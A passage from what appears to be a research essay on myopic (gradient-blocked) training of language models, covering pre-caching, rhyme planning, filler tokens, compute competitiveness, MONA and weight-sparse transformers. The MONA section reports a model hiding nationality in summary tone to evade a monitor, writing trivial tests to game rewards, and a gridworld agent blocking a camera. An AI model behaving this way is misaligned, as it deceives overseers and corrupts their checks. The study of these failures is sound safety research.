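Features with extremely high or low Q tended to be active on code and other formal text. When Rofin and colleagues fitted a log-normal distribution to each group, the spread was 1.63 for formal features and 1.23 for the rest. A feature two standard deviations above the median on the log scale has a Q about 26 times the median among formal features and about 12 times among the others. High values make sense in code, where an opening bracket may need a matching one forty tokens later. Strengthening high-Q features also made the model write more code and punctuation, but strengthening low-Q features did not.

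A high Q means that later predictions depend heavily on the feature, but it doesn't prove pre-caching. The model may have learned the feature because it helps predict the next token elsewhere. Q also describes only the finished model, and the balance between the two gradients may have been different earlier in training.

Rofin and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict tokens up to five positions further ahead, and checked which features the probes relied on. If probes succeed because of pre-caching, they should rely most on high-Q features, which have the largest relative effect on later predictions. Instead, the correlation between a feature's Q and the probes' reliance on it was negative at every distance. The researchers call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

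That explains fairly convincingly why probes succeed, but it doesn't show that pre-caching matters little, because a prepared feature need not identify any particular later token. In the Conditioned Majority task, the model needs a record of which tokens came after an A, but the record at a single position reveals little about the answer. A probe for future tokens would mostly fail to detect this record. Better probe results in larger models may therefore come more from better breadcrumbs than from additional pre-caching.

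### Planned rhymes

Researchers get stronger evidence by changing a hidden state and checking whether the model then writes something different. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example, Anthropic's work on its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model continued the line *He saw a carrot and had to grab it* with *His hunger was like a starving rabbit*. At the line break, its hidden state already contained features for *rabbit*. When the Anthropic team suppressed them, the model wrote *habit* much more often, and the words leading up to the rhyme changed too, as in *His hunger was a powerful habit*. The team could also insert *green*, which doesn't rhyme, and get a line ending in *green*. Maar and colleagues object that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, which outsiders can't check.

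In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) ran a similar test on open models of many sizes. They gave each model a first line such as *She felt a sudden sense of fright* and let it write the second. Then they replaced the hidden states at one position, in every layer, with those from a prompt whose first line ended in *fear*. The table shows how often the second line then rhymed with the substituted word, based on 100 samples from five pairs of prompts.

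| Model family | Parameters | States replaced at the rhyme word | States replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| | 1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| | 4B | 42% | 7% |
| | 8B | 53% | 2% |
| | 14B | 63% | 7% |
| | 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 | 1B | 37% | 1% |
| | 4B | 78% | 0% |
| | 12B | 90% | 0% |
| | 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 | 1B | 59% | 2% |
| | 3B | 87% | 0% |
| | 8B | 79% | 0% |
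| | 70B | 75% | 2% |

Replacing the hidden states at the rhyme word in every layer is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt, so the third column mostly measures how well each model rhymes. Unsurprisingly, this tends to improve with size among the smaller models.

The line break is more informative, because the next token is only the first word of the new line, and the rhyme comes about eight tokens later. Only the largest Gemma model relied on what it had stored there. When Ma and Rui replaced hidden states one layer at a time, changes at the rhyme word stopped having much effect around layer 30 of 62, just as changes at the line break began to have one. They traced most of this transfer from the rhyme word to the line break to five attention heads. Since the rhyme does little to help predict a word like *and* at the start of a line, this is probably the clearest example of pre-caching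 in these studies. But choosing a rhyme early might help slightly with predicting the first word, so part of the mechanism could be a breadcrumb.

The result fits a size threshold within the Gemma 3 family but not across families, so architecture or training must matter too. Llama's 70B model shows nothing similar, while Maar and colleagues found that changing the line break also worked in Gemma 2 9B, even though the larger Gemma 3 12B failed the test.

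Probes can be misleading evidence of preparation because they can detect information that a model doesn't use. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the hidden state at the line break and from the one at the next token. In Gemma 3, the line-break probe did better by 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters and by 38 at 27 billion. It also clearly did better in the largest Qwen and Llama models, but replacing the states at the line break in those two models had almost no effect on the rhyme.

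### Whether the words before the rhyme lead up to it

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states at the end of lines that rhyme with, say, *pain*, subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with *sick*, and added 1.5 times the difference to the hidden state at one position in a new poem. They used whichever layer and position worked best, usually an early layer at the rhyme word. In most models, the new rhyme then appeared about as often as the model normally produced any rhyme. Only the models that rhymed worst fell well short of this.

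Maar and colleagues tested whether the rest of the line also prepares for the rhyme by deleting the first line and the last word of the second, then asking the model to supply the missing word. All the models restored the original rhyme more often than chance, although the prompt no longer called for a rhyme. After the models were steered towards a new rhyme, the words they supplied matched it at a similar rate. The researchers conclude that planning starts at 1 billion parameters or below and becomes stronger with size. It was also stronger in models trained to follow instructions than in their base versions.

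Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same effect in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found little of it. They identified features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and swapped them for those of another couplet. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, this produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The 14-billion-parameter model normally rhymed about 60% of the time. But the new words in the middle of the line didn't make the new rhyme more likely, since the model produced it equally often after the words it had originally written, with the features still swapped.

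Both studies may be right, because their tests differ in sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen's model could still get the rhyme from the altered first line, which may have been enough regardless of the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so even a slight bias in the remaining words could affect the result. In Hanna and Ameisen's account, larger Qwen models start the second line with little planning. Near its end, features that mark the approaching line ending direct attention back to the first line, where the model gets the rhyme. If so, the model does most of the computation for the rhyme at the positions where it needs the result, as one would expect of a myopic model.

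### Planning that already helps with the next word

Hanna and Ameisen count something as planning only if a representation of a later word both causes the model to produce that word and shapes the words before it. In their example, *The capital of Texas is Austin*, a model may represent *Austin* as soon as it reads *Texas*, but this falls short of their definition because the model can predict *is* without knowing the capital. The definition is a poor guide to what myopic training would remove. Such training would not reward computing *Austin* early, which is pre-caching, but it would still reward a plan that improves the very next word.

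Their clearest results concern this second kind of plan. After *Someone who handles financial records is*, a model should write *an*, because the next word will be *accountant*. The Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose *a*, which is more common in English. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models did better, and the 14-billion-parameter model chose *an* more than 80% of the time when it was required.

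Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, which break a feedforward layer's computation into features, and found features for the planned word that were active before the article. Where models had correctly written *an*, setting these features to zero made them less likely to do so. Where models had failed to write *an*, multiplying the features by five made it much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. These mid-sized models seem to have the mechanism but often fail to activate it. On a similar task, they could work out that one dog was left and still write *there are 1 dog*.

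This is good evidence that thinking ahead becomes more common with size within one model family. In janus's terms, it is evidence against cognitive myopia, which blocking gradients between positions was never supposed to produce. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with those gradients blocked would have the same direct incentive to represent *accountant* before writing *an*. It might still do worse if working out the profession depends on features that earlier positions would otherwise have prepared.

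### Better answers after meaningless tokens

Filler tokens seem to offer a more direct test. If a prompt has a row of dots between a question and a request for the answer, the model has nothing difficult to predict at the dots, so any useful work it does there helps only with the answer.

Small transformers could use such tokens only after Pfau and colleagues trained them specially to do so, and the training data in the multiplication experiment also included the padding zeros. Large models now benefit from filler without this training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) recount in *Reading Between the Dots* that an early study of commercial models found no benefit from replacing written reasoning with dots. Greenblatt later found that several newer models did benefit. With 300 counting tokens, for example, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that require three linked facts rose from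 18% to 34%.

Brauer and colleagues tested large open models on four tasks. In the first, the model adds a given number to a single fact, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93. In the second, it adds two facts together. In the third, it gives a letter from a name that it first has to find, and in the fourth, it solves a small system of equations. The table gives the accuracy without filler, then with filler.

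| Model | One fact | Two facts | Letter | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% → 72% | 21% → 24% | 61% → 70% | 31% → 61% |
| Kimi K2 | not reported | 27% → 36% | 69% → 75% | 18% → 36% |
| Kimi K2.5 | not reported | 39% → 48% | not reported | 31% → 46% |

The gains didn't consistently increase with model size. A Qwen model with 480 billion parameters gained only 4 points on the letter task and nothing on addition. DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, gained more on the equations than Kimi K2, which has a trillion. DeepSeek also trained V3 with multi-token prediction, which rewards computing information before it is needed to predict the next token. Nobody seems to have run the test on several sizes of one model family, so the contrast between older and newer models may be due to better training data or methods instead of more parameters.

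Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 leading models on multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting the variables in code. The largest gain from filler was 13 percentage points, but the effect depended on the model, the task and the kind of filler. Qwen3-235B gained from all 17 kinds when counting variables and from none in nested arithmetic. In multiplication, some fillers helped and others hurt. Certain word lists cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy to nearly zero, apparently because the model stopped giving short answers.

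Extra tokens can also help when the model can't use them to work on the question. In one of Baherwani and colleagues' experiments, filler tokens still improved Qwen3-235B's multiplication when their positions couldn't attend to the question. The improvement may have come from a change in how the model distributes its attention.

Brauer and colleagues provide better evidence of real computation. Filler before the question gave no benefit, as expected if the model has to read the question before it can work on it. They also took pairs of one-fact questions that differed only in the fact and copied the keys and values at the filler positions from the first question to the second. This raised the first question's answer from 96th place to 11th in DeepSeek V3's ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. So the filler positions held information about the particular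 question, and the model used it.

This still might not be pre-caching. Ordinary text contains many questions followed immediately by their answers, so a model is directly trained to start computing the answer as soon as a question ends. The same parameters also operate at the dots, where their results become breadcrumbs for the position that gives the answer. In the equations task, Brauer and colleagues found that the intermediate values appeared at the dots in the same order across layers as when DeepSeek V3 answered immediately. That looks more like the usual answering process spread over extra positions than a new procedure for using them.

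The task with two facts is harder to explain that way. The first fact appeared mostly at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both facts were usually still present but the sum was missing. This separation across positions is closer to what pre-caching would produce. DeepSeek V3 also gained least from filler on this task, only 3 points.

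### Whether a model could manage without these mechanisms

All these experiments alter a model after training. If damaging the hidden state at a line break spoils a rhyme, that model relied on the hidden state, but a model trained differently might have rhymed just as well without it. In the table of rhymes, for example, Gemma 3 27B stores the rhyme at the line break, while Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B read it from the rhyme word when they need it. Training Gemma under a restriction that prevented its method might have led it to use the other one, with little or no loss in accuracy.

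In the sine task, by contrast, the myopic models found no good substitute and failed almost completely. Interventions on an ordinary model can't distinguish these two situations, because the model depends on what it prepared in both. Stronger signs of preparation in larger models are therefore compatible with a growing, constant or shrinking myopia gap, since larger models may also find substitutes more easily.

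The choice of tasks makes estimating a loss in nats even harder. Researchers study rhymes because a rhyme obviously requires attention to a distant word, but rhymes are rare in training data. If one token in 10,000 is a rhyme, and preparation triples the probability of the right word there, the average loss falls by about 0.0001 nats. On ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted a token eight positions ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies would. Preparation for ordinary text could still be valuable, since such a probe might not detect it, as with the record in Conditioned Majority.

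Running the same tests on an ordinary and a myopic version of one model would connect the two kinds of evidence. If the myopic version still had a feature for *accountant* before the article, that feature wouldn't depend on pre-caching. If it no longer stored a rhyme at the line break but rhymed equally well, it would have found another way to rhyme. If it rhymed less well, the difference would show how much the missing preparation had helped with rhyming. Wu and colleagues' largest pair, at 2.8 billion parameters, should be big enough for the rhyming test, because Maar and colleagues could already steer models with 1 billion. However, both versions started from the same ordinary checkpoint, so a mechanism that survived in the myopic one might be left over from its earlier training.

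## Whether constrained training could compete

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of competitiveness that help in judging whether a developer could adopt a safety restriction. A method is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could adopt it and keep some of that lead. Performance competitiveness requires the finished system to fill the economic roles that people want advanced AI to fill. Hubinger considers doing nothing as unacceptable as an unsafe proposal, and a method too expensive for anyone to use amounts to doing nothing.

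Myopic training could fall short on accuracy or running cost. A myopically trained model runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same size but predicts less accurately. A developer can make up for that with a larger model and more training text, but then each token costs more to generate. For example, recovering 0.12 nats at 124 million parameters takes a model that is about a quarter larger and costs about a quarter more to run.

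### GPT-4's compute for GPT-3's performance

In a LessWrong discussion of Wu and colleagues' paper, one commenter expected preparation to matter considerably more at larger scales, and guessed that training with a stop-gradient might produce only a GPT-3-level model from GPT-4's training compute.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which takes about 3.15 × 10^23 operations. OpenAI hasn't published a figure for GPT-4, but a common estimate is 2 × 10^25, or about 63 times as much. OpenAI released the two models nearly three years apart, so losing a factor of 63 in compute would probably erase any realistic lead a company had.

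The factor of 63 is probably too low. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with 40 billion parameters and 800 billion tokens would reach the same loss with 1.9 × 10^23 operations, which raises the factor to about 105. Training methods also improved after GPT-3, and *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* puts the drop in the compute needed for a GPT-3-level model at 170-fold. If the myopic run may use GPT-4's methods, the ordinary run it is compared with should too, which raises the factor by however much of that improvement OpenAI had already made.

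The guess doesn't require the myopia gap to grow. With GPT-4's compute and 20 tokens per parameter, a developer could train a model with 408 billion parameters. Under the corrected formula, its reducible loss would be 0.084 nats, compared with 0.191 for GPT-3. A gap of 0.11 nats, slightly less than the 0.12 measured at 124 million parameters, would raise its loss to GPT-3's level. With the formula's original constants, the gap would have to be 0.17 nats.

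The table shows how much compute an ordinary training run would need to reach the same loss as a myopic run with GPT-4's compute. All the figures come from the corrected formula, starting from a gap of 0.12 nats at 124 million parameters.

| How the gap changes with size | Gap at GPT-4's compute | Equivalent share of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks in proportion to reducible loss | 0.007 nats | 1/1.5 |
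| Shrinks more slowly (exponents lower by 0.02) | 0.023 nats | 1/4 |
| Stays the same | 0.12 nats | 1/150 |
| Doubles | 0.24 nats | 1/2,000 |

So the guess is about right if the gap stays constant, and far too pessimistic if the gap shrinks along with the reducible loss. Both results also extrapolate the formula well beyond the models used to fit it. With the original constants, a constant gap would mean the constrained run only matches an unconstrained run with 1/55 of its compute, instead of 1/150.

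None of the myopic experiments comes close to showing which of these rows is right. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 from random parameters using about 2 × 10^17 operations, and GPT-4 took roughly 90 million times as many. Their Pythia comparison reaches 2.8 billion parameters and shows a growing gap, but every model in it started from an ordinarily trained checkpoint. Extrapolation has a much better record for ordinary training. *Will scaling work?* recounts that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with the same methodology. A similar forecast for myopic models would require a series of runs that were all myopic from the start.

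### Between the loss and the finished product

Even a reliable forecast of a myopic model's loss would not tell us how useful the model is. A myopic model and a smaller ordinary one with the same average loss would probably have different strengths, so "GPT-3 level" may describe the myopic model's loss accurately but not its abilities. The myopic model has more parameters in which to store facts, so it might do better on questions that need a single lookup and worse on ones that require combining computations from several positions.

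How much a weakness matters also depends on the task. In the multiplication experiment, the myopic model got 26% of the products of four-digit and eight-digit numbers right. If a user can check the answers and each attempt succeeds independently, getting a correct answer takes about four attempts on average. If the model fails on the same products every time, more attempts don't help. For a task that nobody can check, 26% accuracy is of little use either way.

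After pretraining, developers usually train language models further with reinforcement learning. In a simple version, the model writes a whole answer, receives a reward *R*, and its parameters move in the direction

*R* · Σₜ ∇ log *p*(tokenₜ | earlier tokens).

Each term in this sum can send a gradient back into the hidden states of earlier tokens, as the loss on *Paris* did in the Eiffel Tower example. A developer could block those gradients here as well. Because *R* multiplies every term, the reward would still raise the probability of a token whose benefit comes a hundred tokens later, but it would not train earlier hidden states to help with later tokens.

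If the developer drops the block at this stage, training starts to reward preparation again. That might recover some of the lost performance, but it would also undermine the reason for training myopically. How much preparation would return probably depends on how long this later training lasts, and it can't be determined from the loss gap at the end of pretraining.

### Writing down what the hidden states don't prepare

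Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This could help a myopic model a great deal, because myopic training rewards computing an intermediate result if the model has to write it as the next token.

Conditioned Majority shows how writing can replace preparation. In that task, the model reads ten letters such as A B C A B C C A C C and must find the one that most often follows an A, but myopic training doesn't reward it for recording which letters do. Suppose that the training text instead contains a line of notes after the ten letters, with a letter copied if it follows an A and a dash otherwise:

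– B – – B – – – C –

The model needs only two of the original letters to write each note, and they are always nine and ten places back. It answers by counting the letters in the notes, which a single attention layer can do. The notes turn the problem into the ordinary Majority task, which myopic models solved.

Writing out steps also gets around the limit set by depth. Results passed through hidden states move up at least one layer at each step, but a written token re-enters at the bottom of the network and passes through every layer again. Some of the measured benefits of preparation may therefore matter little in practice. The filler dots helped DeepSeek V3 solve equations in a test that forbade written working, but a user would normally let the model write the steps down.

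There is reason to doubt that writing notes would close the whole gap. The model has to learn to write them, and most text on the internet gives conclusions without the reasoning behind them. Taking notes is also slow, because a model can read a long document in parallel but must write one token at a time. The model could wait for a question and take notes only on what is relevant, but finding the relevant passages may depend on features that earlier positions should have computed in advance.

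A token also carries much less information than a hidden state. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most 17 bits, while a hidden state in a large model has thousands of numbers. Some of what ordinary models prepare might fit easily in a vector but take many words to express.

The biggest difficulty may be that the model has to read its own written reasoning. Later steps depend on the hidden states of earlier ones, and myopic training does not train those states to help. Suppose an ordinary model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and a myopic one 99.5%. Over 200 steps, if errors are independent and uncorrected, the ordinary model makes no mistakes 82% of the time and the myopic one 37%. Long reasoning could therefore enlarge a small disadvantage, although it could also remove a large one. Training matched myopic and ordinary models on the same solutions, with and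 without the written steps, would show which effect is stronger.

If writing replaced most hidden preparation, that would be attractive for safety because people can read the text. But some experiments on a different kind of myopia show that text can carry information that isn't apparent to readers.

### Reinforcement learning with a short horizon

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested the method mentioned earlier. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action to maximise its immediate reward plus the expected later ones. MONA maximises only

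*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ,

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn a long plan, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer in advance.

In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash reviewed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always matched the correct decision and the sign of the applicant's cash flow matched it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

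With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model soon scored higher than is possible without using nationality, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. Its summary was favourable for a Welsh teacher who earned $355 more than she spent, but described the same finances more doubtfully when the researchers changed only her nationality to English. With MONA, the model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to its decisions.

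If a myopic language model relied more on written reasoning, reinforcement learning could still teach it to hide messages in that reasoning. A gradient block inside the transformer would not prevent this, because the reward for the final decision also reinforces the words of the summary.

In another experiment, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Ordinary training led it to write correct but trivial tests, so bad code could earn high rewards. The model trained with MONA earned less reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer at first so that training had something to improve. Both the loan task and the programming task had only two steps.

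For longer sequences, the researchers used a small grid where an agent earns a point for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects this, but an agent that first blocks the camera can score twice. Agents trained with a longer horizon, meaning that training counted more future steps, were more likely to learn to block the camera. But when the researchers added noise to the overseer's estimates, the agents needed a longer horizon to do the intended task well.

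Farquhar and colleagues give no compute multiplier for MONA, and one number could hardly describe how it compares with ordinary training. MONA almost by definition earns less of the reward that ordinary training maximises, but in the programming task it did better at what the designers actually wanted. It does worse when a good plan looks bad in advance. Their example is Move 37, which baffled experts when the Go program AlphaGo played it but later proved brilliant. MONA would have had great difficulty learning it. They don't recommend the method for today's systems, whose misbehaviour they thought developers could still catch by other means.

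MONA can improve results because rewards are often a poor measure of what people want. Blocking gradients during next-token training has no similar advantage, because the recorded next token is the right answer. A restriction that raises the loss therefore makes the model worse at the task it was trained for, and any benefit has to be something other than better next-token prediction.

### Transformers with nearly all weights at zero

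Weight-sparse transformers are a closer comparison, because the restriction applies during next-token training and raises the loss. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained such models at OpenAI on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with dense matrices and gradually tightened the limit, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each unit has few connections as a result, so its function is easier to trace.

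To measure the benefit, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end in a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it with everything else fixed at its average value. At the same pretraining loss, the parts they found in sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models. The mechanism for quotation marks had 12 components and 9 connections. One unit detected that a quotation mark opened the string, another recorded which kind it was, and an attention head copied the kind to the end.

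The model estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal over the whole preceding text. From this understanding, Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close the list wrongly. Very long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights individually, far more than in dense models.

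Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as an equally capable dense one. Better software and training procedures could lower this requirement, since many units currently end up doing nothing. Adding more weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed also improved capability and interpretability. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely to approach the efficiency of dense ones.

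Compute grew by a factor of 63 in the nearly three years between GPT-3 and GPT-4. At that rate, a factor of 100 to 1,000 would take between three and four and a half years, while the factor of 1.6 for myopic training at 124 million parameters would take about four months. Myopic training therefore wastes far less compute at small sizes. But if its gap stays constant in nats, this advantage could disappear at GPT-4's scale, where its wasted compute would also reach a factor of 100 to 1,000.

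Gao and colleagues suggest training a series of sparse models up to GPT-3's level to learn which mechanisms to look for in other models, not to replace the best dense ones. They also trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with small networks translating between the two, so that changing an understandable unit in the sparse model produced a corresponding change in the dense one. Myopic models could be similarly useful without being competitive. A laboratory could compare them with ordinary models to find out which mechanisms depend on preparation.

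### What myopic training would buy

Researchers have measured the benefit of weight sparsity, but Wu and colleagues only hypothesize a benefit from myopic training. They suggest that a model may be easier to understand if everything it computes at a position serves the immediate next token, and they leave the idea to future work.

The premise isn't quite true, because shared parameters can lead the model to compute something at one position that is useful only in other texts. So an observer who finds a strange feature at *Tower* couldn't conclude that it helps to predict *is*.

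A myopic model could also be harder to understand. In the sum-of-sines task, the researchers could follow the ordinary model's algorithm layer by layer, but the myopic model's internal correlations were much messier. The comparison isn't fair because the myopic model failed the task, but it shows that removing preparation can remove a clear division of labour.

The possible safety benefit is greater for computation that people can't see. Myopic training gives a model little reason to work on an answer while it reads or writes something unrelated, as with the padding zeros, so it would be harder for the model to develop a plan while writing harmless text. The model could still work out a plan from scratch at each position.

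Researchers could adapt Gao and colleagues' method to test the claim about interpretability. They could train a myopic and an ordinary model to the same loss and, for each of a set of tasks, compare the smallest part of each model that performs it. If the myopic parts were no smaller or easier to explain, the main argument for accepting a higher loss would be weak. To compare the models' safety, researchers could train both with the same reinforcement learning and check how often each acts on information that its written reasoning leaves out.

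### Blocking only some of the gradients

A developer might get part of the safety benefit of myopic training while losing less capability. Farquhar and colleagues describe an intermediate version of MONA that counts rewards over the next *M* steps and relies on the overseer's estimate for later steps. A larger *M* usually makes the agent more capable but also gives it more opportunity for multi-step reward hacking.

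In a transformer, one could let gradients pass between positions through a single attention layer and block them in all the others. This would allow induction heads. At *Curie*, the model can record that the preceding token was *Marie* without any earlier position preparing information for it, and the gradient through the open layer can reinforce that record when it helps a later prediction. Training would still not reward chains in which one position prepares information that a second uses to prepare information for a third. Anyone inspecting the model would also know which layer to check for deliberately prepared information.

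Another possibility is to block gradients only beyond a certain distance, since preparing for the next few words is presumably less worrying than preparing for something a thousand tokens away. But limiting the distance of each attention link doesn't limit the total distance, because the training signal could travel further back in short steps, as information does with sliding windows. Limiting the total distance would require tracking how far each gradient has come, or blocking gradients at segment boundaries, as Transformer-XL does.

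These versions would differ in how much loss they recover and how much preparation they allow. If most of the 0.12 nats came from simple records like the one at *Curie*, opening one layer would recover most of it. If most came from long chains, a developer would have to open many layers, and the result would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary model.
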